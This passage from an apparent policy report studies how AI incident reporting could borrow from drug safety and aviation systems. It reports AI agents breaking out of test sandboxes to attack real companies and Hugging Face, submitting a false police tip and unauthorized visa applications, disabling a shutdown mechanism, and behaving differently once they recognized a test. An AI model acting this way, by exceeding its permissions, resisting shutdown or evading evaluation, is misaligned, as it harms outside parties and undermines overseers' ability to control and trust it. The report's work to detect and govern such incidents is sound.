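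According to The Decoder, METR would ask harder questions, such as whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether its training had reinforced the behavior. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a callback could only begin to answer these questions.

### A potential-severity score

The European risk score works badly here because its severity letter depends on how many people could have died. None of the four incidents had an obvious way of causing a death, so each would get an E, the same letter as a passenger's broken wrist. An AI agency would need a scale that also counts stolen data and disrupted services.

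The score's other half, the remaining barriers, is more useful. The barriers in this table are invented for the example.

| Barrier | Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Failed |
| Clear limits on permitted targets | Missing | Missing |
| The model's own judgment | Failed | Stopped the attack, but late |
| Live monitoring of the test | Missing | Missing |
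| Safeguards used in released models | Switched off | Switched off |
| Defenses of outside systems | Removed the software within an hour, but one company's database was exposed | Failed at one company |

If each barrier is worth one point, both incidents score 1 out of 6 under the European counting rules, so there was very little to prevent greater harm.

Giving a point for the research model's judgment is too generous, because that barrier was closer to luck than to a safeguard. Anthropic restarted the model many times from the moment it recognized a real company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of these replays. An analyst can therefore measure how reliable the barrier was, which the analysts of the snowplow incident had to guess.

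### What caused the incidents

Engineers often use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the harm and works back to the conditions that produced it. In this case, the harm required both an open route to the internet and a model that kept attacking once it got there. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the open connection was a cause. It is harder to explain why the models kept attacking.

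*If we had a misalignment warning shot* separates mistakes, in which a model causes harm without realizing it, from misalignment, in which it knows it is violating the user's intent and proceeds anyway. The behavior alone often doesn't show which one occurred. In one of the article's examples, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

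*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework, looks for causes in the system, its context and its reasoning. All three contributed to the Mythos 5 incident. The context included the false statement about internet access, and the model's reasoning explained away evidence that the statement was false. The system's training was also a likely factor. Anthropic had removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure instead of getting around a legitimate obstacle, and now considers the removal a mistake. However, it found no single root cause.

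### Replay as a form of rechallenge

Rechallenge is rare in drug reports, but it is possible for almost any AI incident if the developer still has the model and can properly isolate the replay. The record can also be much more detailed than a patient's chart. For example, the transcript of the Mythos 5 run covers about 1,880 actions and the reasoning the model wrote between them.

Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed one piece of information, and checked whether they continued.

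| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model continued |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
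| Mythos 5 | Explicit statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

Permission was the deciding fact for Opus 4.7. The model had already written that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it stopped when told otherwise. "Mistake" fits best, but the mistake was careless, since the model questioned its permission in only 1.5% of replays.

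Mythos 5 is harder to classify. With the stronger signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it continued just as often. That points toward misalignment. But it abandoned the original plan when the transcript left no doubt that the target was real, which suggests that it would not knowingly attack a real target. "Reckless" describes this behavior better than either of the article's two categories.

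Replaying the same moment with other models helps separate the model's effect from that of its circumstances. Mythos 5 held back on the next step in about 23% of replays from the point where it had committed to publishing the software. Most of the eight other models held back more than half the time, and two always did. Mythos 5's own tendencies therefore look like a "probable" cause of the incident on the WHO-UMC scale. A "certain" rating would require a cleaner rechallenge than these replays provide.

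### Why a replay can mislead

A model's output is partly random, so a single replay is weak evidence. The research model stopped in the original run but rarely stopped when Anthropic repeated the run. Even the 5.5% figure is hard to interpret, because the model's decisions may not be independent. If each set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but it might never stop if its decisions depended heavily on earlier ones.

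Where a replay starts also matters, because a model tends to continue what it has been doing. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when Anthropic reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A replay that starts after a model has begun an attack can therefore make the model seem more likely to persist than it would be in a fresh run.

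Fresh runs have a different problem, since the model may recognize that it is being tested. Anthropic built a simulated version of the scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but only after correctly writing that their surroundings were fake, so nobody can be sure how they would act on the real internet.

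Sometimes the model is no longer available. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model in that attack as an internal prototype. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that developers save at least the full message history and a copy of the files the model was working with. Even then, outside websites may have changed, so another model may have to simulate their responses. An agency should also ask the developer to keep the exact version of the model.

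The developer usually controls all this evidence. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and missed the fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other incident as severe. An outsider would need access to those transcripts to check that result. Anthropic has given METR broad access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

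A company that grants access may also control what reviewers publish. Anthropic could redact or veto publication of an earlier METR review of one of its risk reports, but did neither (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). OpenAI removed some training details about its prototype from the report by Wijk and colleagues.

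Those investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long. They relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### A false police tip

Most incidents don't need this much analysis. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. None of the state definitions would cover it, and a long series of replays would be hard to justify. But the potential harm was greater than the actual harm, because a detective who believed the tip might have investigated an innocent person.

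The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A callback should therefore ask when Anthropic's monitors first flagged the tip, if they did, and how long the company then took to tell the police. The delay was longer for the early Opus 4.6, which entered an outside system in January and went undetected until August.

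## Statistical methods tried on AI incident data

Replaying an incident can help explain why it happened, but an agency also needs to know whether such incidents are becoming more common. Drug regulators look for patterns in large collections of reports, mainly with disproportionality analysis, but AI incident reports don't yet meet the conditions for using that method.

### What disproportionality analysis needs

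The test compares products by the share of their reports that concern one event, so it needs many reports, many products, consistent coding and reports about other events as a baseline.

| Requirement | FDA drug reports | Developers' reports to US states | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many reports | Millions | Probably a few a year | 1,460 incidents |
| Many products | Thousands of drugs | A handful of developers | Many, but mostly from well-known companies |
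| Consistent coding | Standard medical terms | A short description | Several schemes, none applied to every incident |
| Usable background | Thousands of other events | Almost none | Whatever journalists cover |

The states will struggle most to get a background of other reports for comparison. Since the other kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, deception may be the only kind reported in most years. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares deception's share of one developer's reports with its share of the other developers' reports. Both shares would be 100%, so the PRR would be 1 for every developer, however often its models deceived it.

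A mix of events would not help much if there were still few reports. Suppose a state has 12 reports. Developer A filed four, three of them about deception, and other developers filed eight, two of them about deception. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 75% ÷ 25%, or 3, which is above the usual threshold of 2. But if the 12 reports were assigned at random, with four going to A, A would get at least three of the five deception reports 15% of the time. If a reviewer recoded one of the other developers' reports as deception, the PRR would fall to 2.

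People disagree about how to classify AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues asked raters whether entries in the AI Incident Database matched a written definition. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.56 for injuries and damage involving driverless cars and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm. A small language model agreed with the raters about as well as they agreed with each other, so software might help classify incidents, but the researchers tested only one model, once.

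### Three reports one year and eight the next

Suppose a state receives three reports one year and eight the next. If the underlying rate stayed the same, each of the 11 reports was equally likely to fall in either year, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses give a split at least as uneven as 3 and 8 about 23% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.23), so the increase is compatible with no change in the underlying rate. The p-value would fall below the usual 0.05 only if the second year had at least 12 reports.

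A confidence interval shows how little a small count reveals about the long-run average:

| Reports in a year | 95% interval for the yearly average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |
| 30 | 20 to 43 |
| 300 | 267 to 336 |

For a count of three, the interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and true averages within it are reasonably compatible with the count. The state would receive three or more reports in only about 2.5% of years if its true average were 0.6, and three or fewer in only about 2.5% of years if it were 8.8.

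These calculations assume that incidents are independent and that reporting habits stay the same, but neither assumption is safe. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an Anthropic employee told California legislators that the company had searched its test logs because of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. An analyst who sorted incidents by disclosure date would see a cluster in July, partly because one company's announcement had prompted another to look.

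A count of zero is just as hard to interpret. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that other developers could have had similar events without disclosing them. Two of the companies it named, Meta and Google, later confirmed intrusions by their own models.

California's count may leave out even the best-known cases. According to Mission Local, a state emergency official said that OpenAI's attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a proposal to expand incident reporting. If the legislature approves it, the number of reports could jump without any change in the models.

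### How news coverage drives public counts

Public databases have more entries, but their counts depend on what journalists write about. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for driverless cars by comparing monthly counts in the AI Incident Database with those from California. The state requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days.

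From January 2019 to February 2025, the two counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies reported at least one collision to the state every month. Allowing for news delays of up to six months didn't produce a significant correlation. Some mismatch is expected because the database isn't limited to California and few newspapers cover minor collisions. Still, a regulator with only the database could hardly have told when collisions were increasing.

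Reading the news stories was more useful than counting them. From the database alone, the researchers could tell when the company Cruise started and stopped operating driverless cars in California. This was an easy test, however, because they already knew the history.

Several other features of news-based databases distort the counts:

- **Prominence.** In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found between one and 58 reports per incident in the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI also has a huge number of users and gets intense press coverage, so this ranking doesn't show that its products are unusually dangerous.
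- **Changing attention.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects. Public interest in AI brings in more reports as use grows, but journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as they become routine. No fixed correction can deal with both.
- **Duplicates.** The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 on chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

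The databases can also generate news. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post by the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar finding to a "study".

### The 2026 monitoring framework

Mengesha and colleagues designed a framework for comparing two periods with whatever public data exist. It responds to four problems with raw counts:

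| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| Analysts define incidents in different ways | Write a precise question: who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts, and over what period |
| A more harmful system looks the same as a more widely used one | Estimate harm and exposure separately |
| Missing data look like an absence of harm | Grade the evidence, and give no answer if it is too weak |
| Absolute numbers depend on reporting | Compare trends, so that constant biases cancel out |

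The last response works only while the bias stays constant. It would have failed badly for Philips breathing machines, because reports surged after the recall.

The analyst then classifies the trend. It is "mitigating" if exposure is growing but harm per exposure is falling, and "escalating" if harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't shrinking. If exposure is shrinking, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it falls. An analyst who can't establish the trends in both exposure and harm per exposure calls the question "unclassifiable".

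The researchers tried the framework on five questions, mostly comparing 2024 with 2025:

| Harm | Change in harm | Change in exposure | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of driverless cars | 537 to 1,021 | 57 million to 187 million miles | Mitigating (91% probability) |
| Chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm | 2.4 million to 4 million conversations | 4 million to 12 million conversations | Mitigating (58.6%) |
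| Data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled attacks | Unclear | Unclear | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | Unclear | Rising | Unclassifiable |
| Losses to deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

The result for driverless cars is the most convincing. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Companies must report these crashes to a federal agency, although the researchers had to estimate part of the mileage.

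The chatbot result is much weaker, because nobody counted those millions of conversations. The researchers took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied it to US users of all chatbots. They then multiplied the result by the share of ChatGPT's responses in difficult conversations that OpenAI had graded as undesirable. They put this share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

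This calculation measures harm per exposure as the share of undesirable responses. The finding that it fell therefore depends on OpenAI's grading of its own models and on the assumption that its competitors improved equally. The 58.6% also depends on a rough judgment that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. With a factor of three, the same formula gives "mitigating" a little under 40%, and "unclassifiable" becomes the most likely result.

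The three unclassifiable cases could not be classified because data are missing. For example, investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Without that number, an analyst can't tell whether scams became more effective or just more common.

### Large collections of complaints

The FBI receives enough complaints for statistical analysis, and about 4,400 of the 2025 investment fraud complaints mentioned AI. But victims rarely know which model produced a fake video, so analysts can't compare products. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) adds that many victims never complain, and that the FBI's earlier figures counted voice-cloning fraud under broader categories. The paper uses the data to judge whether complaints are growing, not to estimate the total harm.

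Complaints about chatbots would be more suitable, because users usually know which product they were using. Suppose a consumer agency receives 20,000 of them. In 40 of the 2,000 complaints about product A (2%), users say that it encouraged self-harm. Users say the same in 180 of the 18,000 complaints about other products (1%). The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is therefore 2, and the count is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. An analyst should then read the 40 complaints. If product A is a companion app for lonely people, the analyst should also compare it with similar apps, as drug regulators compare drugs for the same disease.

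### Rates from developers' logs

Developers' logs can supply the denominator that drug reports lack, usually a count of sessions.

An incident rate is more useful when its denominator includes only sessions in which the event could have happened. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 test runs, or 21 per million, with a 95% interval of 4 to 62. A wider search brought the total to four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about 0.008 per million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because the denominator grew, not because the models became safer.

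In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether a new version of its model deletes users' files without permission less often than the old one:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with access to files | 5 million | 15 million |
| Confirmed events | 30 | 45 |
| Events per million sessions | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 95% interval | 4.0 to 8.6 | 2.2 to 4.0 |

Version 2 has more events but half the rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.3 to 0.8. This excludes 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but other explanations are possible.

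**The detectors may differ.** Suppose the monitor for version 1 caught 80% of events and the monitor for version 2 caught 40%. The true event counts would be about 37.5 and 112.5, or 7.5 per million sessions for both versions. Differences this large are realistic, since Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once it no longer had access to the model's reasoning. A company that improves its detector may also look worse than a competitor that doesn't.

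A difference in incident rates between two versions of an AI system may reflect a change in how people use it. Suppose both versions delete files 11 times per million coding sessions and once per million other sessions. If coding makes up half of version 1's sessions and a fifth of version 2's, their overall rates are 6 and 3 per million sessions, although neither version is safer at any task.

A developer can largely solve both problems by running the two versions at the same time, assigning sessions to them at random and using the same detector for both. The developer should also plant known examples to measure how many the detector catches in each version. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would be impractical, because even at a rate of 7.5 events per million sessions, a reviewer would have to read about 133,000 sessions on average to find one.

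**An outside analyst may not get the logs.** Users' conversations can be very private, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from disguised or aggregated data. An agency could instead ask for monthly totals, along with the detector's version and measured catch rate. It would have to trust the developer's decisions about which sessions to include and which alerts to confirm, unless an independent reviewer could check those decisions at the company.

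### What counts as one event

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but about 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in it. Figures for the wider problem also vary. California's governor refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, while Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) describes a far larger number under investigation.

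The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose 25 of version 1's 30 file deletions came from one broken software tool on one afternoon. If the developer counts these as a single event, version 1 has six events, or 1.2 per million sessions, and version 2, whose 45 events were all separate, looks worse. The original interval for version 1 was also too narrow, because it treated 25 deletions with one cause as independent.

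An agency can avoid choosing a single unit by recording several. For example, an update might cause a model to recommend the wrong dose of a painkiller in many different apps:

| Unit | Count | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1 | Deciding what the developer must fix |
| Affected apps | 40 | Deciding which companies to warn |
| Sessions with a wrong dose | 3,000 | Calculating a rate |
| People harmed | 12 | Judging severity |

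If the agency asked only for "the number of incidents", one developer could answer 1 and another 3,000 for the same fault.

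## What the reporting systems share, where they differ and what happened when they were copied

Someone has to read AI incident reports, and someone has to fix the problems they describe. The older aviation and medical systems divide this work in different ways, and the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois leave much of the division undecided.

| | NASA (ASRS) | European aviation | FDA drug reports | FDA device reports | US state AI laws |
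|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics | Aviation staff, usually through employers | Manufacturers, doctors, patients | Mostly manufacturers | Frontier developers |
| Compulsory | No | Yes, plus a voluntary channel | For manufacturers | For manufacturers and partly for hospitals | Yes |
| Protection for the reporter | Confidentiality, waiver of FAA penalties | Just culture rules | Privacy | Private litigants can't use hospitals' reports | Exemption from public records requests |
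| Who reads | People with long aviation experience | The employer, then the national authority | Clinical reviewers, helped by statistics | FDA analysts | State offices, still hiring in New York |
| Reports per analyst | Unknown now; about 10 part-time analysts in an older count | Unknown | Unknown | 6,700 in 1995, if they had read them all | Unknown |
| Follow-up | Callbacks | Employer must analyze and fix | Requests for medical details | Often no final finding in the 1990s | Named contacts in two states, no deadline to answer |
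| Publication | Narratives without names | Yearly reviews | Coded fields, quarterly list of signals | Public database, with gaps | Yearly totals without names |
| Feedback | Alerts, CALLBACK | Employer must tell its staff | Label changes | Safety alerts | None specified |

All five systems depend on somebody deciding to report, and none can produce a reliable incident rate from reports alone. They differ most in what happens after a report arrives.

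### Acting on reports or storing them

The number of reports doesn't fully explain why some systems act on them and others don't. The FDA now receives more than a million reports a year on drugs and more than a million on devices. Its drug reviewers have a rule to read all reports about a new drug weekly for three years. Its device analysts had no effective rule for choosing what to read, at least from 2003 to 2007, when even most of the urgent five-day reports waited in the queue.

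This comparison is only suggestive. The figures come from different years, and drug reports are easier to sort because they usually name the drug, while device reports often lacked the model number.

Someone with the power to fix the hazard must also act on the reports. NASA's notice about the dazzling lights at Dallas-Fort Worth worked because it reached the people who controlled the lights. At Reagan National, the FAA had warnings, data and the power to move the helicopter route, but left it in place until the fatal collision. European law requires companies to respond to their own reports, which is meant to prevent such inaction, but nobody has shown that this duty prevents accidents.

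The systems also differ in whether they track results. NASA asks recipients of its alerts what they did in response, and knows of action taken on about one in six. In 2009 the FDA couldn't tell which device reports had led to an inspection. Recording the outcome of each report takes little effort, and without that record an agency can't learn whether its work is useful.

Aviation may also owe some of its success to pilots' personal interest in preventing crashes, which no other system can copy. A pilot who reports a confusing runway may have to land on it again next week and would be on board if it caused a crash, whereas a surgeon or an AI engineer doesn't face that risk.

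### Hospitals copied the collecting

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large network of hospitals, copied ASRS most closely. In 2000 it agreed with NASA to create the Patient Safety Reporting System, which took voluntary, confidential reports from hospital staff. NASA removed the names from the reports and looked for lessons in them, as it does with pilots' reports.

The VA had also set up its own safety program a year earlier, in which a hospital team investigates a serious event or close call and sends proposed changes to the hospital's director. The team can inspect the infusion pump and interview the nurse. NASA's analysts could telephone the nurse, but they couldn't change anything on the ward. Because the VA had both programs at once, any improvement in safety is hard to attribute to NASA's.

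England's National Reporting and Learning System opened in 2003, after a government report had cited aviation as a model. In its later years it received about 2 million reports a year, most of them about events that caused no harm. At the pace of the FDA's device analysts in the 1990s, England would have needed about 300 people to read them all. National staff concentrated on reports of death and severe harm, so a report of a revealing near miss could easily go unread.

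A large database wasn't always necessary. England's patient safety agency issued its alert about concentrated potassium in 2002, before the national system opened.

Carl Macrae criticized health services for celebrating their report totals, and argues that they copied the practice of collecting reports more than that of investigating them. In the United States, federal inspectors found that hospitals often didn't investigate even the harmful events they knew about, which fits his argument.

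England has since changed how it collects reports and how it investigates incidents. A new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, fully replaced the old database in 2024 and uses machine learning to help staff search the narratives. This may make the reports easier to read through, but it can't replace interviews with the people involved. To conduct those, England created a separate investigation body in 2017, modeled on its air accident investigators, and later gave legal protection to what witnesses tell it. The body carries out at most a few dozen national investigations a year, so it has to choose its subjects carefully.

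### Designs for AI

A central question for AI is whether one system can be used both to learn from incidents and to punish companies for them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that systems with both goals are rare. People won't voluntarily report incidents to an agency that may fine them for doing so. The FAA learned this in 1975, yet Illinois will require AI developers to send their reports to the attorney general.

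Wei and Heim identify seven design choices for a reporting system: the policy goal, who reports to whom, what type of incident counts, how close it must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what the recipient does with the report. The state AI laws specify most of these in detail but contain little about the last.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from several kinds of witness. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, which draws on one central system and at least ten others. Air traffic staff file 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. The overall rate is far higher than the roughly 6% of drug reactions that typically get reported, but bird strikes often leave visible evidence, such as a dent or a dead bird. When a model deceives its developer, the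 only evidence may be a log that nobody outside the developer can see.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also want more than one channel. Their brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, combines three:

- Companies must report certain incidents.
- Companies and individuals can report others voluntarily.
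- Members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups can report what they see.

The three channels would reach different witnesses, but the same incident could be reported through all three, so the channels would need a common format and a shared case number for each incident. Dixon and Frase want a single authority to set minimum requirements, because voluntary reporting in US health care left gaps and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

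They also propose an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents. If Macrae is right about hospitals, the board is the part governments are most likely to leave out, because a reporting form is much cheaper than a team of investigators.

The attack on Hugging Face is an example of what happens without such a board. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules didn't require an outside investigation or make OpenAI share the lessons with other developers. The brief recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers have made the fixes they promised.

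### What the US government asks for

Federal agencies began to adopt some of these ideas in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed another incident. A model had been told to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed.

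The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A few days later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

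Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the main definition of a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The practices also cover near misses. An attack in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving doesn't count as a control incident.

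This definition is much broader than the one in the state laws and would probably cover the visa applications. Under the practices, developers would also keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and strengthen their controls before restarting it. These steps include the investigation that hospitals neglected, but the practices are voluntary. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

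### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The technology industry has proposed its own system. On August 4, 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, the security company CrowdStrike and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 organizations, helped write it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

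Members would report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited somebody else's system without authorization, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a real target after its operator suspected a problem. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft's rule that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would therefore have to report an incident even if it had believed the target was simulated, which is what Anthropic's models had been told.

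The deadlines below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive.

| Deadline | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, if appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Members would also have to preserve the prompts, the agent's actions and its permissions. An analyst would then have many of the facts that the state forms don't cover.

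The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model and describes it as a system for analyzing and responding to flight accidents. This is wrong, because NASA tells people not to send accident reports to ASRS. In a similar comparison, Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the software around an AI agent, which can record everything the agent does, is like a flight recorder that experts examine after an accident.

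Accident investigators such as the NTSB examine flight recorders, while ASRS analysts work mainly from what people write and say. SAFE would have to do both, and investigation costs far more per case.

SAFE also lacks OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it most needs. Neither company, whose models' intrusions preceded the proposal, is a member of the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Both have a separate agreement with Google and Meta to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how the agreement is used were unclear.

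The alliance joined the Linux Foundation in September (Linux Foundation, 2026). That month, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE was a draft and not yet a working exchange.

### Who should read the reports

No organization in AI combines expertise, a lack of enforcement power and commercial independence as NASA does in aviation.

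SAFE promises neutral governance, but companies that sell AI chips and security products helped to write its rules. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the draft admits governments only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no public institution the role NASA has in ASRS. He once reported himself to ASRS for flying through the edge of restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of his instructions. He trusted the system because NASA had no commercial interest in the outcome.

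The nonprofit evaluator METR has the expertise, but it depends on access from developers, who may control some of what it publishes. The state offices can demand reports, but their connection to enforcement makes them a poor choice to receive voluntary ones.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards and doesn't regulate companies, looks like the closest match. It is behind the October practices along with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, and the practices provide for sharing reports with all three. A developer would need to know in advance whether any of these agencies could pass its report to prosecutors. Congress could settle this by limiting who sees the reports and for what purpose.

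A national body that reads only its own country's reports would still miss incidents abroad. In October, Singapore's prime minister proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), Finland and Norway expected expert talks to follow, but nobody had set a timetable.

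### The case for protecting developers

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards didn't work. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would find the same details just as useful. The company's lawyers will therefore want the report to contain as little as possible.

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis proposes separating AI incident reporting from liability. This could mean keeping the report confidential, barring its use as evidence, waiving a regulator's penalties or shielding the company from lawsuits altogether. Some of these protections would disadvantage people harmed by an incident much more than others.

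An invented example shows why protection might work. Suppose an incident will cost a developer $5 million in lawsuits if it becomes known. If the developer hides it and somebody finds out, the developer pays the same $5 million plus a fine. It saves money by reporting only if:

chance of discovery × (lawsuits + fine) > cost of reporting

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost if a hidden incident comes out | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above |
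|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, no protection | $5 million | $6 million | 83% |
| $1 million fine, report barred as evidence | $2 million | $6 million | 33% |
| $45 million fine, no protection | $5 million | $50 million | 10% |

The second row assumes that lawsuits are less successful when plaintiffs can't use the report. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in all three states, a company that cared only about money would hide most incidents of this kind. Protecting the report reduces the incentive to hide them, but so does a larger fine or a higher chance of being discovered.

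Pilots value the FAA's waiver because the FAA can punish them for the original mistake. Waiving the state's fine for failing to report would not help a developer that does report, because it would not owe that fine.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research institute IAPS, recommends safe harbors, rules that protect a company from legal liability arising from its participation in a reporting system. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. The deposit would give them a financial reason to report without taking anything from victims.

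SAFE offers no safe harbor. Its backers expect companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about attacks.

### The case against, and the position of employees

Unlike a pilot, who may lose a livelihood over a misheard instruction, an AI developer is a company that profits from taking risks. Broad immunity would let it make other people bear the losses from those risks. Aviation has no precedent for such immunity, because the FAA waiver excludes accidents and deliberate violations, and European law leaves injured people free to sue.

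Legal protection may also increase reporting less than its supporters hope. US law stops private litigants from using a hospital's device report as evidence, unless the reporter knew it was false. But in the early 1990s, hospitals reported far fewer deaths to the FDA than manufacturers did.

A reader commenting on Accascina's article pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray off course whether or not its pilot files a report, but the public knew nothing about several AI incidents until the companies disclosed them. If an incident is unlikely to be discovered, a company gains little from immunity because staying silent already protects it. This is a strong argument for independent access to logs, with or without a safe harbor.

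The federal government may already be trying immunity. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, says that in mid-November the White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. This account is unconfirmed, and such a limit would not necessarily protect anyone from criminal charges. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Justice Department told companies in December that it would investigate and prosecute AI misconduct.

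An engineer at an AI company is more like a pilot than the company is, because the engineer may see a near miss firsthand and may lose their job for reporting it. California and Illinois protect certain employees who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the law, but many useful reports would not describe a violation. The FAA supports at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers, and an AI agency could start with one for engineers and testers.

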